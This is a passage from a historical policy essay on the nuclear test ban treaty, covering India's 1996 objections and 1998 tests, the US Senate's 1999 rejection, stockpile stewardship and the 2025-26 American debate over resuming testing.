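Ghose said on 20 June that India would refuse to sign but let other countries go ahead, as long as the treaty did not depend on India's ratification. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan insisted that India's ratification be required. Pakistan's ambassador argued that if one country kept the right to test, nobody could expect its rivals to accept a one-sided restraint.

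The draft of 28 May required ratification by 37 states, including India, that would host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the monitoring network, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later Ramaker produced a new draft that instead listed 44 states with nuclear reactors. India was on that list too, and withdrawing monitoring stations could not remove it.

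Indian officials said that the negotiators had changed the rule to trap India after it refused. This is true of the 44-state list, but the previous list had also included India, and Ghose had objected to it on 20 June. The new draft removed India's way out of this existing condition.

India complained that the rule violated its sovereignty by making the treaty depend on a country that had refused to join. Ramaker replied that India remained free to decide and would have no legal obligations if it stayed out. India also complained that the rule implied coercion. If the treaty had not taken effect within three years, the states that had ratified it could meet to consider measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification, and Indian officials feared that this meant sanctions.

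Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state, wrote to Gujral on 8 August that the United States did not read the clause that way, and offered to put this in a formal exchange of notes. Gujral answered that one government's assurance could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty.

The same day, India proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. The negotiators rejected the proposal, and Shah said they had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto". Far more than 65 states have since ratified the test ban, so under India's formula it would have been in force for many years, without India as a member.

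America's treatment of China made things worse. Clinton had announced on 26 July that the United States would support the June draft "without change", as an American delegate reminded the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. The Americans then agreed to change the voting rule on inspections because China might not sign otherwise. They made this concession after India had already said that it would not sign.

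The conference worked by consensus, so any one member could block a decision. On 20 August, Ghose said that India would not let the conference forward the text to the General Assembly in any form, according to a United Nations press release (1996). RFE/RL (1996) reported that Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, called India insincere and said that it opposed the ban only to keep its nuclear option. India and Iran then blocked the conference from sending even a report that left out the treaty. Australia bypassed the veto by taking the text directly to the General Assembly.

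On 10 September the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Ghose told the assembly that India would never sign "this unequal Treaty", and that the treaty would never enter into force while it contained the 44-state rule. Thirty years later it is still not in force, although India is not the only country holding it up.

### Whether simulation allows better weapons

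As part of India's complaint about laboratories, Ghose predicted in August 1996 that subcritical experiments, lasers and computer simulations based on past tests would lead to a "fourth generation" of nuclear weapons. The phrase usually means weapons that work on new principles, such as fusion weapons that need no fission primary to set them off.

Holum had made the opposite prediction in January. He said that without tests the nuclear powers could not confidently develop X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, weapons designed to produce microwaves or extra radiation, or new kinds of very small warheads. He had a diplomatic reason to stress these limits, because the Energy Department's recent announcement of subcritical experiments in Nevada had reduced the goodwill the United States had won with zero yield.

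Since then, the United States has not announced any fourth-generation weapon or any of the exotic weapons on Holum's list, but it has given old warheads new uses and started work on new warheads.

| Weapon | What changed | Nuclear parts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-11 | A bomb that can penetrate the ground | Taken from an existing bomb | In service since 1997 |
| W76-2 | A submarine warhead with a much lower yield | Modified from the W76 | Deployed from late 2019 |
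| Reliable Replacement Warhead | A new warhead with wider performance margins | New design, close to tested ones | Cancelled in 2009 |
| W93 | A new submarine warhead | To be based on tested designs | Planned for the 2030s |

The B61-11 came first, within months of the treaty's signature. Engineers put the nuclear parts of an earlier bomb, the B61-7, in a hardened steel case so that the bomb would bury itself before exploding. An explosion just below the surface sends far more of its energy into the ground, so the Air Force could threaten deep bunkers with the B61-11 and retire a much larger bomb. The nuclear parts had already been tested. Engineers still had to show that they would survive hitting the ground, which they could do by dropping bombs that could not produce a nuclear explosion. American officials therefore called the B61-11 a modification, but critics called it a new weapon because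 it could do something the B61-7 could not.

The W76-2 is an even simpler change. The ordinary W76 has a yield of around 90 kilotons, and independent analysts estimate that the new version yields five to eight. The government has not explained how it lowered the yield, but the analysts think engineers disabled the second stage so that only the primary explodes. If so, they no longer had to solve the difficult problem of whether the primary yields enough to set off the second stage. The Pentagon wanted the warhead so it could answer a small Russian nuclear strike with a small American one. Clinton's zero-yield ban did not stop the United States from acquiring a small warhead, because it could modify a large one it had already tested.

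The other two programmes went further. Congress began funding the Reliable Replacement Warhead in the mid-2000s, and the government chose a Livermore design in 2007. The new warhead was supposed to be easier to manufacture and less sensitive to errors, so that the laboratories could certify it without a test. Congress then refused to fund more work, and the Obama administration ended the programme. The W93, which the Trump administration proposed in 2020, is now under development. The NNSA says it will base the warhead on designs that the United States has already deployed or tested, and that the W93 will not need a nuclear test.

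JASON reached its favourable verdict in 1995 on the assumption that the United States would design no new warheads. The B61-11 and W76-2 stay fairly close to that assumption, because their nuclear parts came from older weapons. The Reliable Replacement Warhead departed from it, as does the W93, so the panel's confidence doesn't extend to them.

France is a better example for India's argument, because it later certified two new warheads by simulation, presumably using the robust design from its last tests. Designers can evidently produce new warheads without exploding them if they stay close to a design that has already been tested.

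Ghose was therefore partly right. Simulation has not produced a new generation of weapons, but it has let nuclear powers adapt and replace the ones they had. In the same statement, she made a better argument than her prediction, which was that the simulations would draw on extensive data from earlier explosions. India had data from only one explosion, so the methods the treaty allowed were far less useful to it than to the United States.

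### The May 1998 tests

India had come close to testing before. In December 1995 the New York Times reported test preparations at Pokhran, the site of the 1974 explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The government denied planning a test, and Mistry thinks the threat of sanctions helped prevent one. Indian nuclear scientists apparently asked for permission again in 1997. Prime Minister H. D. Deve Gowda turned them down and later explained that he had been worried about the economy.

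In March 1998 a coalition led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office under Atal Bihari Vajpayee. It had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" after a review of India's defences, but it did not wait for the review before testing. India announced three simultaneous explosions at Pokhran on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and Vajpayee declared India a nuclear weapon state.

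He explained his reasons in a letter to Clinton on 12 May, which the New York Times published. He wrote that India had a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked it in 1962 and had helped another neighbour become a secret nuclear power. The letter did not name China or Pakistan, but it clearly referred to them. It shocked Indian diplomats, who normally avoided singling out countries.

Pakistan replied within three weeks. It announced five explosions on 28 May and one more on 30 May, so that it could claim to match India's total, which included a test in 1974.

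India and Pakistan probably both exaggerated the yields of their tests. India said that one of its devices was a two-stage thermonuclear weapon that yielded about 45 kilotons and another was a fission weapon that yielded around 12 to 15. Seismologists abroad estimated from the shock waves that all three explosions on 11 May together yielded only about 10 to 15 kilotons. Stations outside India did not detect the explosions of 13 May, which India said were well under a kiloton. The seismologists also estimated that Pakistan's explosions on 28 May had around a quarter of the yield Pakistan claimed. These estimates depend on how well the local rock carries vibrations, but uncertainty about the rock is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

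In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had been the project leader for the 1998 tests, sided with the sceptics. He said that the thermonuclear device had fizzled and yielded much less than the government had claimed (Kazi 2014, *India is a de facto member of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). He also doubted the reported yield of the 1974 explosion, which Indian scientists had used as a baseline for the later ones. If they had overestimated the 1974 yield, their estimates for the later tests would also have been too high. Santhanam concluded that India should not rush to sign the test ban, because it might need to test again.

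Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, rejected this the following month. He said that the tests had met all their scientific aims and that India could build fission and thermonuclear weapons of up to 200 kilotons. But Kakodkar was defending his own organisation's work. Santhanam's admission is more believable on the question of yield, because it went against his own interest as a leader of the project and agrees with the seismic estimates from abroad.

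### India adopts the laboratory route

In its statement of 11 May, the Indian government also claimed that the tests had supplied a "valuable database" for designing weapons with different yields and for different uses, and would help Indian scientists towards "a sound computer simulation capability". It said subcritical experiments could support the simulations if necessary.

Less than two years earlier, India had refused the treaty partly because it left these methods legal. The 1998 statement still called for a ban on subcritical experiments, but India now also planned to carry them out if they remained legal. Mistry expected India to stop insisting on the ban, because it could now use the exception itself. One can read this as hypocrisy, as evidence that India had mainly objected to an advantage that only other countries could use, or as both.

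The new database was small because India had carried out only six explosions, at least one of which may have failed. A failed test can teach designers a lot if the instruments show what went wrong. But if the designers believe the device worked, they will adjust their computer code to match a false yield, and the code will then give wrong answers for later designs. Kakodkar's figure of 200 kilotons is more than four times the largest yield India claimed to have measured. Indian scientists could only have reached it by extrapolation, so Santhanam's complaint raises doubts about every large weapon they have designed since.

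Once it had the data from its tests, India became willing to stop testing. On 27 May 1998 the government announced a voluntary moratorium on underground tests and said it was willing to make this legally binding. In August Vajpayee told parliament that India could keep its deterrent credible without further tests. In September he told the United Nations that India wanted to conclude talks on joining the treaty in time for it to take effect by September 1999. France had also carried out tests before signing the treaty.

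India never signed the treaty, and the US Senate's refusal to ratify it in October 1999 removed much of the pressure on India to do so. But India's moratorium has outlasted Vajpayee's government, and the country has announced no test since 1998. India repeated its promise to maintain the moratorium in a 2005 agreement with the United States, which opened the way to civil nuclear trade after 30 years of restrictions. The BJP, by then in opposition, objected that the deal would stop India from ever testing again. Pranab Mukherjee, the foreign minister in 2008, answered that India had the right to test and "others have the right to react".

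### Why India tested

#### The laboratory loophole

Simulation explains part of India's refusal to sign the test ban, but very little of its decision to test. India's objection to simulation first appeared in its proposals in June 1995, after the American programme had become visible and two months before Clinton chose a zero-yield ban. India maintained the objection until the vote. The objection had substance, and a country behind in AI might make a similar one about a compute cap that did not restrict the leader's better algorithms.

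India probably would not have signed even if the treaty had banned laboratory work. By June 1996 Ghose was also citing China and Pakistan, and no major Indian party was willing to give up the option to build weapons. India's willingness to discuss the unchanged treaty after its tests also suggests that the laboratory exception had not been the main obstacle.

The simulation argument may have affected the tests in a different way. A treaty that let only countries with test data keep developing their weapons gave India a reason to collect some data first. The statement of 11 May supports this, but it was a public justification, and the government had every reason to list as many benefits as possible.

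#### China and Pakistan

The Indian government gave security as its main reason, and over the long term this makes sense. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and it later helped Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes. India had also lost a protector when the Soviet Union collapsed. On 6 April 1998 Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a missile with a claimed range of over 1,000 kilometres. On 4 May, a week before India's tests, the Indian defence minister, George Fernandes, called China the main threat to India's security.

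Mistry argues that none of this explains why India tested when it did. India and China had signed agreements in 1993 and 1996 to keep the peace along their disputed border, and China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Vajpayee had said that the Ghauri posed no threat to India, and his office had disowned Fernandes's remarks about China. India had also signed the 1963 treaty only a year after losing a war to China, when its army was much weaker than in 1998.

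Mistry's argument is convincing about the timing of India's decision but less so about the decision as a whole. A government can want nuclear weapons without facing a crisis, because they take years to develop and might be needed in a crisis that nobody can predict. Also, China had no bomb in 1963, and Indian policy changed after it got one.

#### The closing window

The treaty made it riskier for India to delay testing. Indian officials expected the conference planned for September 1999 to put pressure on countries that had not joined, and some feared sanctions despite what Christopher and Ramaker had said. Testing after the treaty took effect would also have drawn a stronger international reaction than testing before.

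The scientists also had a deadline, because the people who had worked on the 1974 device were retiring and younger designers had never had a prediction checked by a nuclear test. The scientists had spent two decades using computers and laboratory experiments to develop new designs, including the thermonuclear one, and wanted to know whether the designs worked.

The closing window for testing also explains how India could test and then offer to join the ban within four months. China and France had carried out their last tests before they signed. India had missed the date for signature but seems to have wanted the same sequence. The pressure to test before the window closed was not enough by itself, however, because it already existed in 1997, when Deve Gowda refused to allow a test.

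#### Domestic politics

India tested in 1998 and not in 1997 because its government had changed. The BJP had wanted an open nuclear arsenal for years, and a small group of its leaders decided to test, with little influence from the diplomats and commentators who had led the campaign against the treaty. The government was also weak. It had won its vote of confidence on 28 March by only 274 votes to 261, and an ally with over 25 seats was causing trouble. The tests quietened that ally for a while.

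The tests were very popular at first, and 91 percent of respondents in a 15 May poll said they felt proud. By early July support had fallen to about 60 percent in one survey and 76 percent in another, and the BJP gained only two seats in June's state by-elections. In response to Pakistan's tests, opposition parties that had begun to attack India's decision rallied behind the government.

Mistry finds the same influence in 1996. That spring's election campaign had made the treaty unpopular, and the minority government that followed could not risk looking soft. He thinks a stable government could have signed in 1994 or 1995, but that is hard to check because the treaty was not finished in those years. His broader pattern, that strong Indian governments accept nuclear limits and weak ones reject them, also rests on only a few cases, though it fits both 1996 and 1998.

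The most plausible account combines these causes. Long-term fear of China and Pakistan made India want the option of nuclear weapons, and the treaty threatened to take that option away. The BJP's arrival in power then determined when India would act. The laboratory loophole gave India its best argument against the treaty and a reason to want test data, but I expect India would have become a nuclear power without it.

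#### Hecker's objection

Siegfried Hecker, the former director of Los Alamos, told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that "whether the US tests or not is irrelevant" to India and Pakistan. They were concerned with each other, he said, and India was also concerned with China. He recalled that he and his colleagues had been unconvinced at the time by some test ban supporters' argument that American restraint would discourage other countries from testing. He also doubted that either India or Pakistan really believed in its calls for disarmament.

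The dates support him. When India tested, the United States had not done so for more than five and a half years. Vajpayee wrote about China and Pakistan in his letter and did not complain about American tests.

But India's complaint in 1996 had been that the United States could do without tests. American restraint could not resolve that complaint, since the United States could refrain from testing only because its laboratories had something else to rely on. Hecker's remark therefore leaves open whether American weapons policy as a whole mattered to India. The treaty Clinton pursued, with an entry-into-force rule that Washington disliked but accepted, also added to the pressure on India to test soon.

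Chinese and French tests in 1995 and 1996 influenced Indian opinion by giving opponents of the treaty some of their best arguments. If the United States had carried out the 15 tests its law allowed, it would have given those opponents more, and China and France could more easily have defended longer series of their own.

Hecker then conceded that if countries do not test, "you really do slow things down". India is a good example. If Santhanam was right, its thermonuclear design did not work properly in 1998, and its scientists have not fully tested a corrected one since. India could have carried out that test at any time, as it has signed no treaty against it. But a test would have broken the promise in its 2005 agreement with the United States and put at risk the nuclear trade it had spent years negotiating.

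## American opponents: the 1999 Senate vote and the 2025 order to test

Unlike India's diplomats, who feared that the American laboratories would do too well without tests, the treaty's opponents in Washington feared that the laboratories would not do well enough. James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in 1997 that stockpile stewardship might prove "too credible" abroad, because other countries suspected the Americans of exploiting a technical lead. He himself expected the programme only to slow a decline in confidence in the weapons.

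On 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with the Democrat Robert Byrd voting "present". Approval needed 67 votes. Fifty Republicans voted against it, as did Bob Smith of New Hampshire, an independent who had left the party that July. Only four Republicans voted in favour. Yet the Senate did not ask for new tests. *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Kitfield, 2000) reported that most lawmakers still publicly supported the moratorium. Many senators could accept the halt in testing but would not commit the country to a permanent ban.

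### How the vote came about

Clinton had sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and kept it in his committee for two years while Democrats demanded a vote. At the end of September 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks. The Democrats accepted, then found that they did not have enough votes to approve the treaty.

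By 7 October the parties were arguing over whether to postpone the vote. According to International Information Programs' *Albright's Opening Remarks Before Senate Panel* (1999), some Republicans wanted to kill one of Clinton's main foreign policy goals, and some Democrats saw a defeat as a chance to attack the Republicans. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a delay, but a small group of conservatives refused to agree to one. At least 13 of the 51 senators who voted no must have signed that letter. Some of them probably thought the treaty needed more study, and others may have wanted to avoid embarrassing the country abroad.

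### What the laboratory directors told the Senate

The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who appeared with them, warned that rejecting the treaty would signal to would-be nuclear powers that it was "open season" for testing (International Information Programs, 1999). The directors were more careful, and a government news report described them as "cautiously optimistic" (USIA, 1999).

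Bruce Tarter of Livermore was the most positive. His *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999) gave a well-supported programme "an excellent chance" of maintaining the weapons without tests, but said it was not a sure thing. He listed progress, including two new supercomputers, the fastest in the world. He also reported that warheads needed more extensive refurbishment than planners had expected, that several major facilities were late and over budget, and that the programme had received less money than it requested in every year since it began. He called the work a race against time, because many of the people who had tested weapons would be gone within a decade.

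The director of Sandia was more doubtful. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, Robinson (1999) told the senators that nobody could guarantee that stewardship would succeed or that the laboratories could prove it had. He and the other directors had called stewardship the best way they knew to maintain weapons without tests, but he admitted that this was close to a tautology, because the government had told them to consider only options without testing. He thought the limits of simulation did not pose serious difficulties for Sandia's own work on the non-nuclear parts. He said that whether the remaining risk was acceptable was a policy question. Browne (1999) of Los Alamos warned in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* that nobody could take the weapons' safety and reliability for granted.

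This testimony was consistent with what the directors had told General Shalikashvili in 1995. In both years they could not promise that stewardship would succeed. Shalikashvili had asked only whether tests were absolutely necessary, so their uncertainty had helped the ban. In 1999 it counted against the treaty, because the sceptical senators asked whether stewardship was good enough to rely on. Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1997 hearing, had put the question in almost those words. His staff had met senior officials from the laboratories and the Energy Department, and nearly all of them would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until stewardship was more mature.

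*Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1999) lists letters against ratification from six former defence secretaries, including Schlesinger, and from Henry Kissinger. John S. Foster, Jr, a former director of Livermore, opposed the treaty on purely technical grounds in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr* (1999).

### Schlesinger's gap before 2010

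Schlesinger, who had run the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, argued in his 1997 testimony that the United States had kept its weapons reliable by replacing them with newly tested designs before they grew old. It expected a warhead to last about 20 years. Under a ban it would have to keep warheads longer and replace worn parts with new ones that could never be quite identical. The people who had learned from tests would retire, and their successors would be on what he called an "unlearning curve". The new laboratory machines would take about a decade to build, and scientists would then need more years to run experiments and judge the results.

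Confidence would therefore fall for years before the programme could do much about it. After the Senate vote, Kitfield quoted Schlesinger as saying that stewardship might begin to stop the decline when it matured around 2010, but that how far confidence would have fallen by then was "a matter of judgment". Robert Barker, the former weapon designer and Pentagon official, told the 1997 hearing that the Energy Department's own curves showed confidence falling until the new facilities opened and then rising again.

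Schlesinger admitted that the decline would matter little for a country that only wanted to deter attacks on its own territory. His worry about ageing parts mattered because the United States had also promised to protect NATO and Japan, and was about to expand NATO. If the Baltic states joined (as they did in 2004), he said, they could not be defended with conventional forces, and Washington would have to rely on nuclear threats. Allies who lost faith in American warheads might build their own.

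He was right that the machines would be late. He expected the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's fusion laser, in 2003 at the earliest, and it did not achieve ignition until December 2022. But he was too pessimistic about computers. He told the senators that even greatly improved machines could not simulate a weapon in three dimensions, which designers need to do because warheads decay unevenly. Victor Reis, the official in charge of stewardship, disagreed at the same hearing. In October 1999 Tarter reported that Livermore's new computers had made detailed three-dimensional calculations of effects that designers had long suspected of influencing performance.

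It is harder to say whether confidence fell as Schlesinger predicted. Every year the directors have certified that confidence in the weapons is high enough, but it could have declined somewhat and still be high enough. Barker pointed out in 1997 that nobody had said how much confidence was enough, how much the country had already lost, or how much more it could lose before it had to test. From 2001 the laboratories developed a method of comparing margins with uncertainties, which gave a partial answer, but the directors still had to judge how large the ratio should be.

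### Barker's missing tests

Barker objected that testing stopped before the methods meant to replace it had been checked against nuclear explosions. At Congress's request, the Energy Department had designed the Test Ban Readiness Program to make those checks. According to *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker* (Barker, 1999), the program would have run for ten years, with about ten tests a year. The government would then have known how well the methods worked, but the program ended when testing stopped in 1992.

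This point is stronger than the general complaint that simulation is imperfect, because correctly predicting a new explosion is much better evidence than matching an old test that designers have already used to tune the code. Barker thought that only a programme of this kind could show whether stewardship worked.

A programme of 100 tests over ten years would have run past the 1996 deadline that NPT members had set for a ban. Bush's officials thought 15 tests were too few for the comparison, so the practical choice was to go without it or postpone the ban by about a decade. Even a completed programme would have checked the codes only against the warheads of the 1990s, and designers would still have had to extrapolate to a 50-year-old weapon with remade parts.

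It probably would not have won Barker over either. In 1997 he told the senators that stewardship would never give the same confidence as testing, and that at least six tests a year were the only demonstrated way to maintain the weapons. He saw no benefits in ratification. But he called the programme "brilliant" and urged Congress to fund it fully, and he thought the United States should have both stewardship and testing.

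His evidence that tests were needed came partly from his time at the Pentagon, from 1986 to 1992. About once a year, he said, the Energy Department told him that an entire type of weapon was unsafe or might not work, though the day before it could have fully assured him that the weapon was fine. Borrowing an analogy from John Nuckolls, a former director of Livermore, he said a country can tolerate a few "lemons", single weapons that fail, but a "recall" affects every weapon of the same model. He also cited Bush's 1993 report to Congress, which found that about a third of the designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after they entered service.

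These figures deserve some weight, but many of the faults came from hurried or incomplete design, as the JASON panel had found in 1995. The types that remained in service had better test records. Some faults can also be found without an explosion. Barker wrote that tests had been critical to finding or fixing the problems "in some cases".

His safety argument was weaker. He complained that only three of the nine weapon types due to stay in service had all three of the most modern safety features, and that the missing features could not be added to the others without tests. Yet the same Bush report judged the weapons safe enough that adding them to the existing stockpile was not worth the cost. He also worried that the United States would be unable to respond to new military needs. Robinson disagreed, because the laboratories could adapt old, tested designs with lower yields. The low-yield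 W76-2 warhead later showed that Robinson was right, at least for modest changes.

### The other objections

Some objections would have remained even if the simulations had been perfect. Robinson told the senators that nobody could verify compliance with a zero-yield ban, so some countries might observe it more strictly than others. He had negotiated verification rules for an earlier treaty that limited Soviet and American tests to 150 kilotons, and the Senate approved that treaty unanimously once those rules were in place. That vote suggests that verification was a serious concern for senators and not just an excuse.

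The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, published a week before the vote, added that Russia and China could use their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council to block any punishment for cheating. But its main objection was that the ban would put the United States on an irreversible path to nuclear disarmament. As evidence it quoted the treaty's preamble, which calls the end of testing an effective measure of disarmament. India, by contrast, had complained that the preamble committed the nuclear powers to far too little.

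Schlesinger also disliked the treaty's permanence. He recalled that President Carter had sought a ten-year ban that allowed tests of up to two kilotons, about the smallest that monitors could then detect. He told the 1997 hearing that he would be more comfortable with a treaty like that.

| Objection in 1999 | The opponents' argument | Could better simulation have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Confidence would fall before the new tools were ready, and nobody had checked the codes against new tests | Mostly, given time |
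| Safety and new needs | Designers could not add some safety features or produce wholly new warheads | Partly |
| Permanence | The country would take on an unknown risk for an unlimited time | Partly |
| Disarmament | Weapons nobody can test will lose their credibility | Partly, if the weapons stay reliable |
| Verification | Monitors cannot detect very small tests, so rivals could cheat | No |
| Enforcement | Russia and China could veto penalties | No |
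| Party politics | Each party suspected the other's motives over the timing | No |

Senators often combined these arguments. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Republican from Texas, said in a *Senate Floor Speech* that the treaty had to be acceptable on both reliability and verification. She called the new tools for examining warheads "unbuilt and unproven". The laboratories had made this criticism easier. Tarter told Kitfield that without the new facilities the laboratories could not keep from overestimating their own skill. Such statements helped win money for the facilities, but they also suggested that confidence in the weapons depended on machines that did not exist yet. The funding that had helped win over the laboratories in 1995 therefore gave opponents an argument in 1999.

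Kitfield found that the Senate hardly debated the details of stewardship, though doubts about it lay behind much of the opposition. A senior Republican aide told him that the technical questions soon became murky, and that uncertainty led to anxiety and then distrust. Reis thought the treaty lost because the Senate never debated it as a single package with Clinton's safeguards, which were supposed to reassure the military that the country would test again if a serious fault appeared. Stewardship was his programme, so he had reason to blame the procedure rather than the programme.

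Schlesinger had predicted the result six years earlier, in a July 1993 Wall Street Journal article that he later gave to the committee. He wrote that, because of Clinton's handling of the issue, any treaty that barred low-yield testing would fall short of the 67 votes it needed. He complained that the administration had ignored Senate Republicans other than Mark Hatfield, the main sponsor of the 1992 law. The stewardship programme barely existed then, so some opposition was settled before anyone could judge it as a substitute for testing.

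Later events suggest the same. President Obama said in 2009 that he would pursue ratification, but he never brought the treaty to a vote. By then the computers were thousands of times faster than in 1996, and the programme had more than a decade of certificates behind it. If doubts about simulation had been the main obstacle, this progress should have won over some Republican senators, but without a vote nobody knows how many.

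### The National Academies' answer

General Shalikashvili, by then retired and advising Clinton on the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical objections. Its panel reported on 31 July 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* reprints the summary. The panel's experienced members included three former laboratory directors. Albert Narath, who in 1993 had asked for money in place of tests, and Richard Garwin both served on it.

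The panel concluded that the United States could maintain confidence in its existing weapons without testing, and that this confidence need not decline. An ageing stockpile would create more work, but inspection, computing and scientific understanding could improve at least as fast. The panel judged that they already had, and that confidence in the weapons was "better justified technically" in 2002 than when testing stopped.

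The panel also thought that critics exaggerated what past tests had done. Barker had told senators that the Pentagon took one weapon at random from the inventory every year and exploded it. The panel found that, with two exceptions, these yearly "confidence tests" had used newly produced weapons. The tests showed that the production line was working but gave little information about ageing. Even when the United States could test as often as it liked, nobody had identified a need to test old weapons regularly.

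The panel dealt with Schlesinger's gap by questioning how much the most expensive machines mattered. It called them useful in the long run, and good for attracting scientists, but thought it would be "very unfortunate" if confidence in the next decade seemed to depend on them. It considered inspection, skilled staff, wider performance margins and the ability to remake parts more important, so in its view confidence did not have to wait until 2010. The laboratories had made a different case to Congress.

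However, the panel preferred to fix ageing weapons by remaking parts to their original specifications, and the trouble with Fogbank showed that the government could not always do this. The laboratories have therefore needed more simulation than the panel expected. The panel also did not believe that stewardship would let the laboratories certify new nuclear designs without tests, unless they accepted much lower confidence or went back to simpler weapons.

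All of this depended on resources that were adequate "and properly focused". The panel wanted better factories, a small production line for plutonium pits at Los Alamos, and budgets stable enough to keep good staff. It warned that the large facilities should not crowd out this work. Adequate funding was not guaranteed. Kitfield reported that the House of Representatives had tried to cut $600 million from the programme for fiscal year 2000, when its budget was about $4.5 billion.

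The Academy's second study, in 2012, reached the same conclusion, again on condition of sufficient resources and a national commitment. It found that the laboratories' technical capabilities were better than the 2002 panel had anticipated, but warned that the inspection programme had recently not supplied enough data to judge the effects of ageing. Congress has since provided much more money, although a large part of it pays for factories and new warheads. Neither study specified what level of resources would be sufficient, so a critic can always argue that the condition has not been met.

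#### Could rivals gain from hidden tests?

The 2002 panel also answered the charge that Russia or China would cheat. It judged that with the monitoring network complete, nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. In hard rock in most of the northern hemisphere, monitors could identify explosions down to about 100 tons. The best way to cheat would be "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the rock. Experts often assumed that a cavity could reduce the signal by a factor of 70, but only one test had achieved this, at a yield of about 0.4 kilotons.

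The countries best able to hide small tests would gain least from them because they already had many advanced weapons. Russia and China could use hidden tests to prove compact weapons of up to a kiloton or two, or to partly develop primaries, but the panel thought this would add little to the threat they already posed. If they tested secretly just to keep old weapons working, the United States would be worse off only if it could not maintain its own, which the panel did not expect. The panel considered having no ban more dangerous than having one that a few countries violated, because without a ban many more countries might acquire advanced weapons.

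### The 2025 order and the charge against China

The treaty remained unratified, but no president ordered tests. Then, on 30 October 2025, just before meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. In the arms control podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that many of its tests involve no nuclear explosion. Some people expected underground explosions, while others thought Trump was talking about missiles, which the Pentagon does test. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clear this up. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

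In February 2026 officials said more precisely what the order meant. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reported that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States would return to testing on an equal basis with China and Russia. He ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere and left the timing to Trump. The State Department had accused Russia of low-yield tests in 2024. As evidence against China, Yeaw said that instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020. He said it was almost certainly a single explosion, which he thought China had probably muffled in a large cavity.

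China called the allegations "outright lies" and a pretext for American tests. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, said that his monitors had not detected any event that looked like a nuclear test. But he added that they could only detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller one could have gone undetected. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined satellite images of Lop Nur, China's test site, and found no unusual activity or conclusive evidence of an explosion.

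The estimated yield depends heavily on whether the explosion took place in a cavity. Seismologists often estimate the yield of an explosion in hard rock with a formula such as *m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. For a magnitude of 2.75, this gives about 0.005 kilotons, or five tons. If a cavity weakened the signal by the full factor of 70, the true yield could have been nearly 400 tons. Both numbers are uncertain because the formula comes from much larger explosions. Still, the recording is consistent with anything from a trivial experiment to one from which designers could learn something about boosting, and it cannot show by itself that the explosion was nuclear.

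On 24 March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Chinese testing programme had yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said the administration had made no decision about a testing programme, but did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. If he was right, China was doing what the Pentagon had wanted to keep doing in 1995, when it asked for a 500-ton limit on test yields.

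At the hearing Jacky Rosen, a Democratic senator from Nevada, where the American test site is, pointed out that the Pentagon and the Energy Department certified the stockpile every year without such tests. The officials responsible for the warheads did not say they needed to explode one. In May 2026 Wright said there was no technical need to test.

In September the government blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. This was meant to help American monitors recognise the kind of test that China was accused of hiding (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). By early October 2026, almost a year after Trump's order, the United States had announced no nuclear explosion.

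### From reliability to parity

In 1999 most of the technical witnesses against the treaty argued that American weapons might stop working. In 2026 the officials who wanted to keep the option of testing argued instead that Russia and China were testing and the United States was not. The administration that threatened to test was also certifying that the weapons worked.

The parity argument was older. Barker warned in 1999 that countries cheat when they expect to escape detection. He also warned against assuming that other countries' weapons would age at the same rate as American ones, because Russia might have built sturdier warheads that would deteriorate less under a ban. Robinson made a similar point about unequal observance. But their argument depended partly on reliability, because a secret test was most dangerous if it kept a rival's weapons reliable while American ones decayed. Yeaw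 and DiNanno could not easily argue this while their own government was certifying American weapons.

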